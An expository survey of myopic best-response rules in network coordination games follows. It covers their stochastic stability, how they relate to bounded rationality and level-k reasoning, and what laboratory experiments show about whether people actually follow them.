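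In coordination games, the states selected in the long run depend less on which agents revise at the same time. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer show in *Robust stochastic stability* that logit choice selects the states of highest potential under any revision process in symmetric two-action games where an action becomes more attractive as more agents take it. Newton's results extend the stability of the risk-dominant action to coordination games on any network, whether agents revise separately or together.

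This is because two agents who want to match forgo no more payoff by switching one after the other than by switching at once. Once one agent has moved from A to B, its neighbours forgo less than before by making the same move. In the three-agent example, by contrast, the first switch raised the payoff forgone in the second from 0.5 to 9.5, and switching together avoided that increase.

Penna finds a similar contrast outside two-action games. Suppose players choose between parallel links from one place to another and share the cost of the link they use, so that each player pays less when others choose the same link. If a single link is cheapest, everyone ends up on it in the long run, even when players revise together. The worst equilibrium can cost n times as much, where n is the number of players. But when the players' routes start from different places, revising together can again lead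 to worse outcomes than revising one at a time.

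## Why the rule counts as bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents whose information, foresight or ability to calculate is limited. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, write that myopic best response "embodies a primitive form of bounded rationality". The agent has a limited view of its neighbours, although it always picks the action with the highest payoff, which is how economists usually describe a fully rational agent.

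### A perfect choice based on a poor forecast

A best responder forecasts what its neighbours will do and chooses the best action given that forecast. But its forecast is simply that every neighbour will repeat its current action, a belief that economists call static expectations.

Cournot's proprietors show how such a belief can fail. When the first proprietor cuts back to 0.375, he expects the second to keep selling 0.25, but the second moves to 0.3125. The next time, the first expects 0.3125, but the second moves to about 0.328. The errors shrink, so the two still reach equilibrium, but neither learns that the other always responds.

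Authors explain the word "myopic" in different ways. Sysi-Aho and colleagues stress that their agents have no memory and cannot predict how their neighbours will change. Tomassini and Pestelacci call their agents myopic because the agents care only about their immediate payoff. These limitations can occur separately. An agent who cares only about its next payoff could still try to predict its neighbours' next actions. Patience makes no difference to an agent with static expectations, because if its neighbours never changed their actions, the action with the highest payoff now would also have the highest payoff in every later step.

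Szabó and Fáth observe that definitions of perfect rationality usually state what players do not do. The minimal definition requires that players never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and a best responder meets it whenever it revises. Definitions of bounded rationality state what players do: how much history they use, how far ahead they think, how they search for actions and how they switch to better ones. A best responder uses only the latest actions and does not think ahead, but it considers every available action and switches directly to the best.

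### Simon's idea of bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s, is best known for satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough and then stopping. Best response is not satisficing, because the agent compares all its actions. Win-stay-lose-shift is much closer, because the agent keeps any action that earns at least a target amount.

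The two rules can lead to different outcomes. On the path of four with a = 2, d = 1 and b = c = 0, starting from A B B B, agent 2 earns 1 from its link with agent 3. If every agent has a target of 1, agent 2 is satisfied and stays at B. Only agent 1 is dissatisfied, so it switches to B and everyone ends up at B. A best responder in agent 2's position would switch to A to earn 2, and the path can then end up at all A.

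In *Models of Man* (1957), Simon argued that people deal with a complicated situation by building a simplified model of it and behaving rationally within that model, even if the result is far from the best choice in the real situation. A best responder fits this description because it chooses its best action in a simplified model of the network where nobody else moves.

Simon doubted that people could maximise, because real decisions involve too many options and consequences. This is hardly a problem for an agent who only has to compare a count of neighbours with a threshold, but it becomes a problem when there are many actions. If an action is a combination of 20 yes-or-no features, the agent has over a million actions to compare, and it is hard to believe that anyone would check them all.

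### Primitive compared with what?

Sysi-Aho and colleagues also call their agents' decision-making abilities "primitive", meaning that the agents have a little intelligence, whereas those in an earlier version of the snowdrift game had none. The earlier version used the replicator rule, which they interpret as biological evolution, so a change of action there represents a new generation with different genes. Their own agents make decisions, so changes can happen much faster.

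Roca and colleagues also start from imitation and treat best response as more rational. *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games* goes further and describes best responders as rational players who make optimal choices. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) associates bounded rationality with imitation, since people may copy others for lack of the information or ability to decide for themselves. Blume, however, calls the behaviour of the best responders on his grid "boundedly rational in several different ways".

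There is no real disagreement here. Best response requires more reasoning than imitation and less than working out how other people reason.

The extra reasoning can matter in the best-shot game, where an agent should contribute only if none of its neighbours do. *Evolutionary network games* explains that imitators do badly here because they copy actions that are right for someone else. Suppose the centre of a star contributes and the outer agents do not. The outer agents earn more because they get the benefit without the cost. If the centre copies one of them, nobody contributes. A best responder at the centre would see that no neighbour is contributing and would keep contributing.

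### When the forecast is good enough

The usual defence of static expectations is inertia. If agents seldom revise, most neighbours will keep their current actions in the next step. If each of four neighbours independently gets to revise with probability p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)⁴, which is 66% at p = 0.1 but only 6% at p = 0.5.

These figures understate how often the forecast is right, because a neighbour with a chance to revise switches only if discontented. The forecast improves as the network settles, and it is always right in a resting state.

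An agent can also make the right choice from a wrong forecast. Suppose an agent has a threshold of one third and four neighbours who all play A, so A is the right choice if at least two of them stay at A. Even if all four are discontented and p = 0.5, this happens with probability 11/16. The agent is therefore right to choose A 69% of the time, although its forecast that all four would stay is right only 6% of the time.

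However, an agent that seldom revises has to live with each choice for longer. At p = 0.1, it keeps its action for ten steps on average, and its neighbours may revise at any point during that time. For an agent with four neighbours, the chances that none of them gets to revise are:

| p | In the next step | Before the agent's own next chance to revise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 16% |
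| 0.5 | 6% | 3% |

Reducing p further cannot raise the last figure above 20%, because when revisions are rare, they nearly always happen one at a time, and the agent and its four neighbours are equally likely to revise next.

Inertia is therefore a good defence of the rule only if the agent cares mainly about the near future. The second defence is that many people do. *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2022) suggests an interpretation in which this is obviously true, where new players take part in each period and use what earlier players did as a guide. For example, a tourist deciding which side of an escalator to stand on has no reason to care what people will do there next month.

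### Agents who never notice they are wrong

The most obvious objection to static expectations is that an agent can be wrong at every step without noticing. This happens to the two linked agents from the earlier example, who earn 1 each for matching, if one starts at A, the other starts at B, and both revise in every step. Each expects the other to stay put and switches to match it, but the other switches too. After 100 steps, each has made 100 wrong forecasts. A person would probably become suspicious after a few rounds, but these agents keep no record of their forecasts.

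Roca and colleagues call this kind of endless alternation an artifact of the rule and remove it by setting p below 1. This works well for two agents, but the two large groups described earlier can keep swapping majorities at p = 0.5. Although half the agents keep their actions in each step, everyone's forecast of the other group's majority is wrong every time.

A longer memory helps in some games. Under fictitious play, each agent responds to everything it has seen the other do, so myopic best response resembles fictitious play with a memory of one round. Suppose the two agents earn 2 each for matching on A and 1 each for matching on B, and they start on different actions. Under myopic best response, they swap actions forever. Under fictitious play, they swap once, after which each has seen the other play A half the time. This is above the one-third threshold for choosing A, so both choose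 A and stay there.

If matching pays the same on both actions, memory may not be enough. When tied agents keep their current action, fictitious play goes like this:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Share of A each has seen by the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Agent 1: 0; agent 2: 1 |
| 2 | B | A | Both 1/2 |
| 3 | B | A | Agent 1: 2/3; agent 2: 1/3 |
| 4 | A | B | Both 1/2 |
| 5 | A | B | Agent 1: 2/5; agent 2: 3/5 |

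In round 6 they are back at B and A, and the pattern continues. Each agent sees the other play A about half the time, yet they never match. They remember more than a best responder does, but each still assumes the other plays a fixed mix of actions and does not respond.

### Thinking about how others think

In level-k models, agents differ in how many steps of reasoning they use to predict what others will do. Nax and Newton define a level-1 agent as one that expects everyone else to keep their current action, which makes it a myopic best responder. A level-2 agent expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. In one-shot games, level-1 players usually expect others to choose at random, since there is no current action on which to base a prediction.

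Higher levels of reasoning do not always help. Suppose again that two agents want to match, with one at A and the other at B. A level-2 agent expects the other to come over to its own action, so it stays where it is. If both are at level 2, they wait for each other forever:

| The two agents | Both revise in every step | Each revises with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | Never match | Match after two steps on average |
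| Both level 2 | Never match | Never match |
| One at each level | Match after one step | Match after two steps on average |

Nax and Newton point out that the level-2 agents fail because their forecasts are wrong, not because they revise at the same time. Each agent thinks the other reasons less than it does. A level-3 agent would expect the other to wait, so it would switch, just like a level-1 agent.

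Level-2 agents can do much worse than myopic ones on the path of four. Starting from A B B B, agent 3 expects agent 2 to switch to A, so it switches to A itself. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to switch to B, so it stays at B. Agents 1 and 4 also keep their actions. The path reaches A B A B, where everyone earns nothing. It stays there whatever the order of revision, because each agent expects its neighbours to switch to its own action. Myopic agents revising one at a time would have reached all A or all B, where everyone earns something.

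These differences matter less in the long run if agents make occasional mistakes. Nax and Newton prove that the state in which everyone plays the risk-dominant action remains stochastically stable at every level of reasoning, even if levels differ between agents and change over time. The result also holds on networks where some neighbours have more influence than others.

Logit choice shows why. Suppose two agents earn 2 each for matching on A and 1 each for matching on B, and β = 2. An agent who expects the other to play B chooses A by mistake 12% of the time, while one who expects A chooses B only 1.8% of the time. This bias towards A does not depend on whether the expectation is correct. If the two agents revise one at a time, their long-run shares of time are:

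| The two agents | Both at A | Both at B | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Both level 2 | 76% | 2% | 23% |

Both pairs spend most of their time at A, but the level-2 pair is mismatched much more often. As mistakes become rarer, both pairs spend almost all their time at A.

### Looking further ahead

Level-2 agents try to predict the next step, but they still ignore later ones. An agent who looks further ahead may accept a loss now to influence its neighbours.

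Suppose agent 1 on the path of four looks ahead, while the others are ordinary best responders and one randomly drawn agent revises in each step. The path is at A B B B and agent 1 can revise. If it switches to B, it earns 1 in every step from then on. If it stays at A, it earns nothing until agent 2 is drawn, which has probability 1/4 in each step. Agent 2 then switches to A, and agent 1 earns 2 in every step.

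Let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next step. Switching to B is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. The value V of staying at A satisfies

V = δ[(1/4) · 2/(1 − δ) + (3/4)V]

Solving for V shows that staying is better if

(1 − δ)/δ < 1/4

The left side is the interest rate per step that agent 1 applies to future payoffs, and the right side is agent 2's chance of revising in a step. Staying is therefore better if δ is above 0.8. At δ = 0.9, staying is worth about 13.8, compared with 10 for switching.

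A patient agent 1 therefore always brings the network to all A, whereas a myopic one does so only half the time. All B is also no longer a resting state, because a patient agent 1 would leave it at its first opportunity. But if agent 1 is impatient enough, or if agent 2 revises rarely enough, agent 1 makes the same choices as under the myopic rule. The two defences of myopia reinforce each other because the agent's choice depends on how quickly neighbours respond relative to how quickly the agent discounts the future.

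In *Evolutionary Equilibrium with Forward-Looking Players*, Blume (1995) studied players who all correctly anticipate how the population will change. They meet at random rather than on a network. In one version, each meeting lasts only an instant. In the other, players stay with the same partner and keep earning until the whole population is paired up again. Very impatient players behave myopically in both versions. When meetings last only an instant, even patient players behave myopically if chances to revise are rare enough.

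In a two-action coordination game, players who are patient enough and revise often enough move to the risk-dominant action from any starting point, even without mistakes. Under the myopic rule, the outcome can depend on the starting point. If the threshold for playing A is 2/5 and 30% of a large population starts at A, myopic players would move to B, while sufficiently patient players would move to A.

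By Blume's result, patient players with the payoffs in the students' stag hunt would settle on B, although matching on A pays everyone more. His proof covers only equilibria in which all players use the same threshold, and it assumes that mistakes are rare.

Patience would not help agent 1 on the path of four with these payoffs either. Agent 2 would switch to A only if both of its neighbours played A, so agent 1 could keep playing A indefinitely without anyone following it.

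## How people behave in laboratory networks

Researchers can compare each choice a person makes with the best response to the neighbours' choices in the previous round. In some experiments, more than nine choices in ten match it, but Antonioni and colleagues conclude from theirs that people do not follow the rule. The conclusions differ partly because the teams tested the rule in different ways.

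In what follows, A is again the action that pays more if everybody takes it, and B is the safer one.

### A stag hunt with five neighbours

Antonioni and colleagues ran four sessions with 20 students each. In every session, the students played the stag hunt described earlier for 30 periods on each of four networks, and everyone had five neighbours. Two networks were random. The other two consisted of four groups of five, with each student linked to the rest of the group and to one outsider. The team used simulations to choose payoffs that would make best responders behave very differently on the two kinds of network.

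After each period, students saw how many neighbours had chosen each action and what they themselves had earned. They did not see their neighbours' earnings, so they could not copy the most successful neighbour. A best responder chooses A only when at least four neighbours play A, and ties cannot occur.

About 85% of students chose A in the first period, and nearly everyone soon did. The share choosing A did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. In simulations of best responders that also started with 85% choosing A, the share differed between the networks by about 31% from round 11 onwards. When the simulated agents instead followed a rule fitted to the students' choices, the simulations matched the laboratory results.

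To test the rule on individual choices, the team estimated how the chance of choosing A depends on A's payoff advantage over B. If a share x of the neighbours played A, this advantage is 3x − 2 per neighbour. A best responder's chance of choosing A jumps from 0 to 1 when the advantage becomes positive, at the threshold x = 2/3. The estimated jump was only 0.07 on the random networks and 0.09 on the clustered ones. Below the threshold, each additional neighbour playing A raised the chance by about 12 percentage points on the random networks and 16 on the clustered ones, although a best responder would not have reacted. Above the threshold, additional A-players made almost no difference.

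A student's own last choice had a much larger effect. Having just played A raised the chance of playing it again by 57 points on the random networks and 50 on the clustered ones. The team's estimates from all the data together imply roughly these chances of choosing A on a random network, leaving out small adjustments for the period, the session and the order of the networks:

| Neighbours who played A | Best response | Chance of A after playing B | Chance of A after playing A |
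|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0% | 48% |
| 1 | B | 7% | 61% |
| 2 | B | 19% | 73% |
| 3 | B | 32% | 86% |
| 4 | A | 44% | 98% |
| 5 | A | 45% | 99% |

Under myopic best response, a fourth A-playing neighbour should change a student's choice from B to A, but the fourth has no more effect than the third. A student who has just played A and sees three neighbours playing A should switch to B, but stays with A 86% of the time. But because most students chose A throughout, the upper rows of the table probably rest on far fewer choices than the lower ones.

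In two of the eight runs on clustered networks, some groups ended up playing A and others B. Best responders would get stuck in the same way, because a group of five is cohesive enough to keep either action.

### Rings, grids and the size of the loss

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, found a much clearer step at the threshold. Their students in Karlsruhe played 20 rounds in groups of three, on rings or on a wrap-around grid. On the rings and the grid, they knew how many neighbours they had but not the shape of the network. They saw how many of their neighbours had chosen each action. The payoffs were a = 90, b = 10, c = 60 and d = 80, so the threshold was 0.7, and a student with four neighbours should choose A if at least three of them did. On rings of 16 with four neighbours each, they chose as follows:

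| Neighbours who played A | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Share choosing A | After playing B | After playing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 3% | 2% | 23% |
| 1 | 30 | 75 | 12% | 5% | 38% |
| 2 | 50 | 70 | 47% | 24% | 67% |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 91% | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 98% | 66% | 99% |

The share of students choosing A rises by 44 percentage points as the number of neighbours playing A goes from two to three, which is where the best response changes. Among students who made the same choice in the previous round, the share still rises by 29 to 49 points.

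The size of the loss does not fully explain the mistakes. Only 9% of students wrongly chose B when three neighbours played A, although this lost them just 5 points, while 47% wrongly chose A when two neighbours played A, which lost them 20. Students were evidently much more willing to err towards A than towards B. They may have been accepting a loss to bring their neighbours round to A, like the patient agent on the path of four. Doing so is worth less when few rounds remain, and the share choosing A when two neighbours played A did fall, from 52% in the first ten rounds to 40% in the last ten. But it would also have fallen if students had started out too optimistic about their neighbours and gradually learned better.

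Another comparison shows that the loss does matter. On some rings of eight students, each student earned the average of the payoffs from their two neighbours, and on others the lower of the two. In both versions, B is the best response as soon as one neighbour plays B, so best responders would behave identically. But when the neighbours disagree, choosing A earns 20 points less than choosing B in the first version and 50 points less in the second. Faced with disagreeing neighbours, 53% of students chose A in the first version and 36% in the second.

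B made up 28% of all choices on the rings with average payoffs and 75% on the rings with the lower payoff. The 1998 experiment, in which people on a ring settled on the risk-dominant action, used the lower payoff. With average payoffs, which correspond to adding up links, five of the eight groups reached a point where everyone played A, and only two reached a point where everyone played B. The experiments therefore support Ellison's prediction less than the 1998 result suggests, although 20 rounds may be too few for his argument to apply.

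The students on the grid also had four neighbours and received the same instructions as those on the rings of 16, but they chose B 61% of the time, compared with 34% on the rings. Berninghaus and colleagues noticed that students on the grid switched more often, and that students who had seen many switches among their neighbours were more likely to play safe. A myopic best responder would ignore this history. Simulated agents following the same rule on both networks also switched more often on the grid, so the shape of the network alone can produce some of this instability.

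### More than nine choices in ten

The strongest support for best response comes from *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016), which found that 96% of choices in a network experiment were myopic best responses. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) reports the same percentage. Mäs and Helbing deliberately limited what participants knew about others so that they would use myopic best response.

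In one laboratory game, 20 people are arranged in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Preferences for red and blue alternate around the ring. A person earns 1 for each neighbour who chooses the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing the preferred colour. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, each person has two neighbours on each colour, so the bonus makes it best to stay. Best responders who never err would therefore never change colour, and the group would remain split between red and blue.

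With a bonus of 1 for choosing one's preferred colour, two mistakes can spread red around the whole ring. Suppose two people who prefer blue and are separated by one red-lover both choose red by mistake. Each now has three neighbours playing red and one playing blue, so red earns 3 and blue earns 2, including the bonus, and both stay at red. The next blue-lover on either side then faces the same payoffs and switches too, and so on around the ring. With a bonus of 3, blue would earn the first two people 4, so they would switch back to blue.

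Mäs and Helbing found that a rule that predicted 96% of individual choices was still wrong about the group. If each of the 20 people deviates from the rule independently in 4% of choices, at least two deviate in 19% of rounds. Adding random deviations to the rule greatly improved their predictions.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had 20 people all play against one another for 200 rounds, with two types who preferred different actions. More than 92% of choices were best responses, but mistakes still moved every session between the areas around different equilibria at least five times, and one session 27 times.

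### What the mistakes look like

The two experiments gave different results on mistakes. Mäs and Nax found that people made mistakes less often when the mistakes lost them more payoff, as in Blume's logit model, where only the difference between the payoffs of the best response and the mistaken choice matters. In Lim and Neary's data, mistakes depended on the payoff of the best response but not on that of the mistaken choice. Lim and Neary point out that half of the treatments in Mäs and Nax's experiment had only six payoff levels, compared with 80 in their own, which makes it harder to measure reliably whether mistakes there depend on the payoff lost.

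Mistakes in the 200-round experiment also came in runs. After a mistake, the same person made another in the next round about half of the time, compared with 3% to 4% after a best response. Most theoretical models treat each mistake as independent of earlier ones. A mistake that lasts for several rounds gives others more time to follow it, so rare but persistent errors may disturb a convention more than we would expect from the average error rate.

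Some of these choices were deliberate. In surveys after the experiment, some people said they had wanted to signal that they were unhappy with the current state. In one game, when the first type's preferred action was the best response for everyone, people of the second type chose the other action 21% of the time, compared with only 2% for people of the first type. Mistakes became less common in later rounds.

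*Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (2017) reports that groups solved a shared colour-choosing task faster when the researchers put slightly random software agents in central positions. The experiments involved 4,000 people in 230 networks.

### Groups of seven on the internet

*Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics* (Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese, 2022) reports on the largest set of groups, 342 groups of seven people recruited online. Each group had up to 50 rounds to agree on blue or yellow. Participants saw their neighbours' latest choices and earned a bonus only if all seven agreed, and the sooner they agreed, the larger it was.

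The researchers compared seven simple rules. For people without a preferred colour, the best rule predicted about three in four choices. People following it choose the majority colour among their neighbours and keep their last choice in a tie. This is myopic best response with a threshold of one half and the most common tie rule, and it beat a version in which tied agents guess. Predicting how long groups took to agree required adding some randomness to the rule, and replacing 10% of choices with a coin toss worked best.

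Three in four is well below 96%, but participants here earned nothing extra for matching one more neighbour. Until the whole group agreed, following the local majority was a guess about how to reach agreement, so people had reason to experiment. They became more likely to depart from a local majority when it had remained stable and the whole group had still not agreed.

People who had been promised an extra bonus for one colour mostly stuck to it. A rule that they gave in only when all their neighbours had chosen the other colour predicted their choices better than a rule that they gave in to a simple majority.

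### Why the verdicts differ

Once a group has settled, most choices can be best responses even if people don't follow the best-response rule. Suppose students who have just played A make 95% of their choices with at least four A-playing neighbours and the other 5% with three. Based on the estimates for Antonioni and colleagues' students, they would choose the best response more than 98% of the time in the first situation but only 14% of the time in the second. Overall, 94% of their choices would be best responses, even though their probability of playing A does not jump at the threshold. Someone who always played A, whatever the neighbours did, would choose the best response 95% of the time.

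The starting actions affect both the outcome and how well an experiment can distinguish best response from habit. When most people choose A from the beginning, few of them face a choice where the two would lead to different actions. Such choices are more common in groups that start out divided.

Cassar (2007) and Antonioni and colleagues tested different claims about individual behaviour, so their findings can both be true. Cassar's *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* used a stag hunt equivalent to the students' game. According to Antonioni and colleagues, her analysis showed that best response and inertia both help to explain people's choices. Antonioni and colleagues tested whether best response fully explains those choices, in which case the jump at the threshold would be 1. On their clustered networks the jump was 0.09, which fails this test but is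 still significantly above zero.

Cassar found that subjects chose A more often on small-world networks than on rings or random networks, but Antonioni and colleagues consider these differences small and doubt that they are statistically significant.

A third kind of test predicts a whole run from its starting point. In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019) had 240 people play on three networks of 20, where half the people earned more from matching on blue and half from matching on yellow. Their simulated agents became more likely to choose whatever would have been best in the previous round. The simulations predicted 56% of choices on a random network, 72% on a clustered one and 87% on one with a few highly connected people.

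Small differences early in a run can send a group to the other colour, which makes every later prediction wrong. The results on the random network therefore don't show that people there responded less to their neighbours. On the network with highly connected people, the simulations predicted the final colour in ten of twelve sessions and the opposite colour in the other two.

Broere and colleagues also found some evidence of the whole-number effects that appear throughout the theory. Matching on the preferred colour paid 10 and matching on the other paid 8, so people should choose their preferred colour if at least 44% of their neighbours do. Someone with four neighbours therefore needs two of them (50%) to choose it, while someone with five needs three (60%). When the three networks were pooled, people with an even number of neighbours chose their preferred colour more often than people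 with an odd number. When each network was analysed separately, the effect was significant only in the clustered one.

The way payoffs are shown can make best responding easier or harder. Lim and Neary note that Mäs and Nax gave people a table of what each action would earn for every number of neighbours choosing it. People with such a table can find their best response by comparing two entries and picking the larger. People who see only the payoffs for a single pair have to add up the payoffs across their neighbours. The Karlsruhe students also had a full table, which may be one reason their choices changed so sharply at the threshold.

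Antonioni and colleagues describe an experiment, reported by My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer in 1999, in which people played stag hunts either with everyone or with two neighbours on a ring of eight. People on average played best responses when everyone met everyone, but a kind of imitation fitted their choices better on the ring. Play on the ring also often ended at A, although noisy best response favours B there. An experiment that hides neighbours' payoffs cannot detect this sort of imitation.

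Even people who want to give the best response may misjudge the payoffs. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) had people play coordination games with varying payoffs. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to such imprecise thinking. People coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range. If people perceive payoffs imprecisely, their choices should change gradually around the threshold, as many of these experiments found. Imprecise perception would not explain why people's own last choice affects their next one so much.

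### Inertia or differences between people

A revision probability p below one would make people repeat their choices. If they play the best response whenever they revise, the chance of choosing A is

p × (1 if A is the best response, otherwise 0) + (1 − p) × (1 if the last choice was A, otherwise 0)

The jump at the threshold is then p and the effect of the last choice is 1 − p, so the two should add up to 1. In the estimates of Antonioni and colleagues, they add up to 0.64 on the random networks and 0.59 on the clustered ones. On the random networks, the effect of the last choice was 0.57, which implies p = 0.43, but the jump was only 0.07. Inertia can therefore account for the persistence they measured but not for the small size of the jump.

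The rings of 16 in Karlsruhe fit this model better. Students whose last choice was no longer the best response switched between 62% and 77% of the time, as they would with a p of about 0.7. When the neighbours were evenly divided, however, only 33% of those who had played A switched to B, and 24% of those who had played B switched to A, a switch that a best responder would never make.

Persistence can also arise without inertia if people differ in how often they choose each action. Suppose that, when their neighbours are divided, half of the people choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, independently in every round. Someone who has just played A probably belongs to the first half, so the chance of another A is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. After a B, the chance of an A is only 32%. The last choice appears to change the chance of an A by 36 percentage points, although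 it influences nobody. Berninghaus et al. and Antonioni et al. both acknowledge that their data are consistent with either explanation.

Gaisbauer and colleagues allowed for each participant's general leaning towards blue or yellow, which partly separates that leaning from the effect of their last choice. Having chosen a colour last time still multiplied the odds of choosing it again by about 14. This is good evidence that people stick to their choices, at least in this game, but it does not show that they failed to reconsider. They may have looked at their neighbours and decided to stay, perhaps to make it easier for others to join them.

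The design of an experiment can add inertia too. In Lim and Neary's experiment, people had ten seconds for most of their choices, and the computer repeated the last action of anyone who was too slow.

This distinction affects whether groups settle on the same action. Two mismatched people who choose at the same time will eventually match if they are only slow to revise, as in the earlier example. If people instead differ permanently in whether they respond, two who always respond will keep swapping actions, two who never respond will stay mismatched, and only a pair with one of each will match.

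Earlier choices could help distinguish the explanations. If the neighbours' actions stay the same and p = 0.43, the effect of a person's choice shrinks from 57 percentage points after one round to about 6 after five. In the example with two kinds of people, a choice from five rounds ago, taken by itself, predicts the next choice as well as the latest one does.
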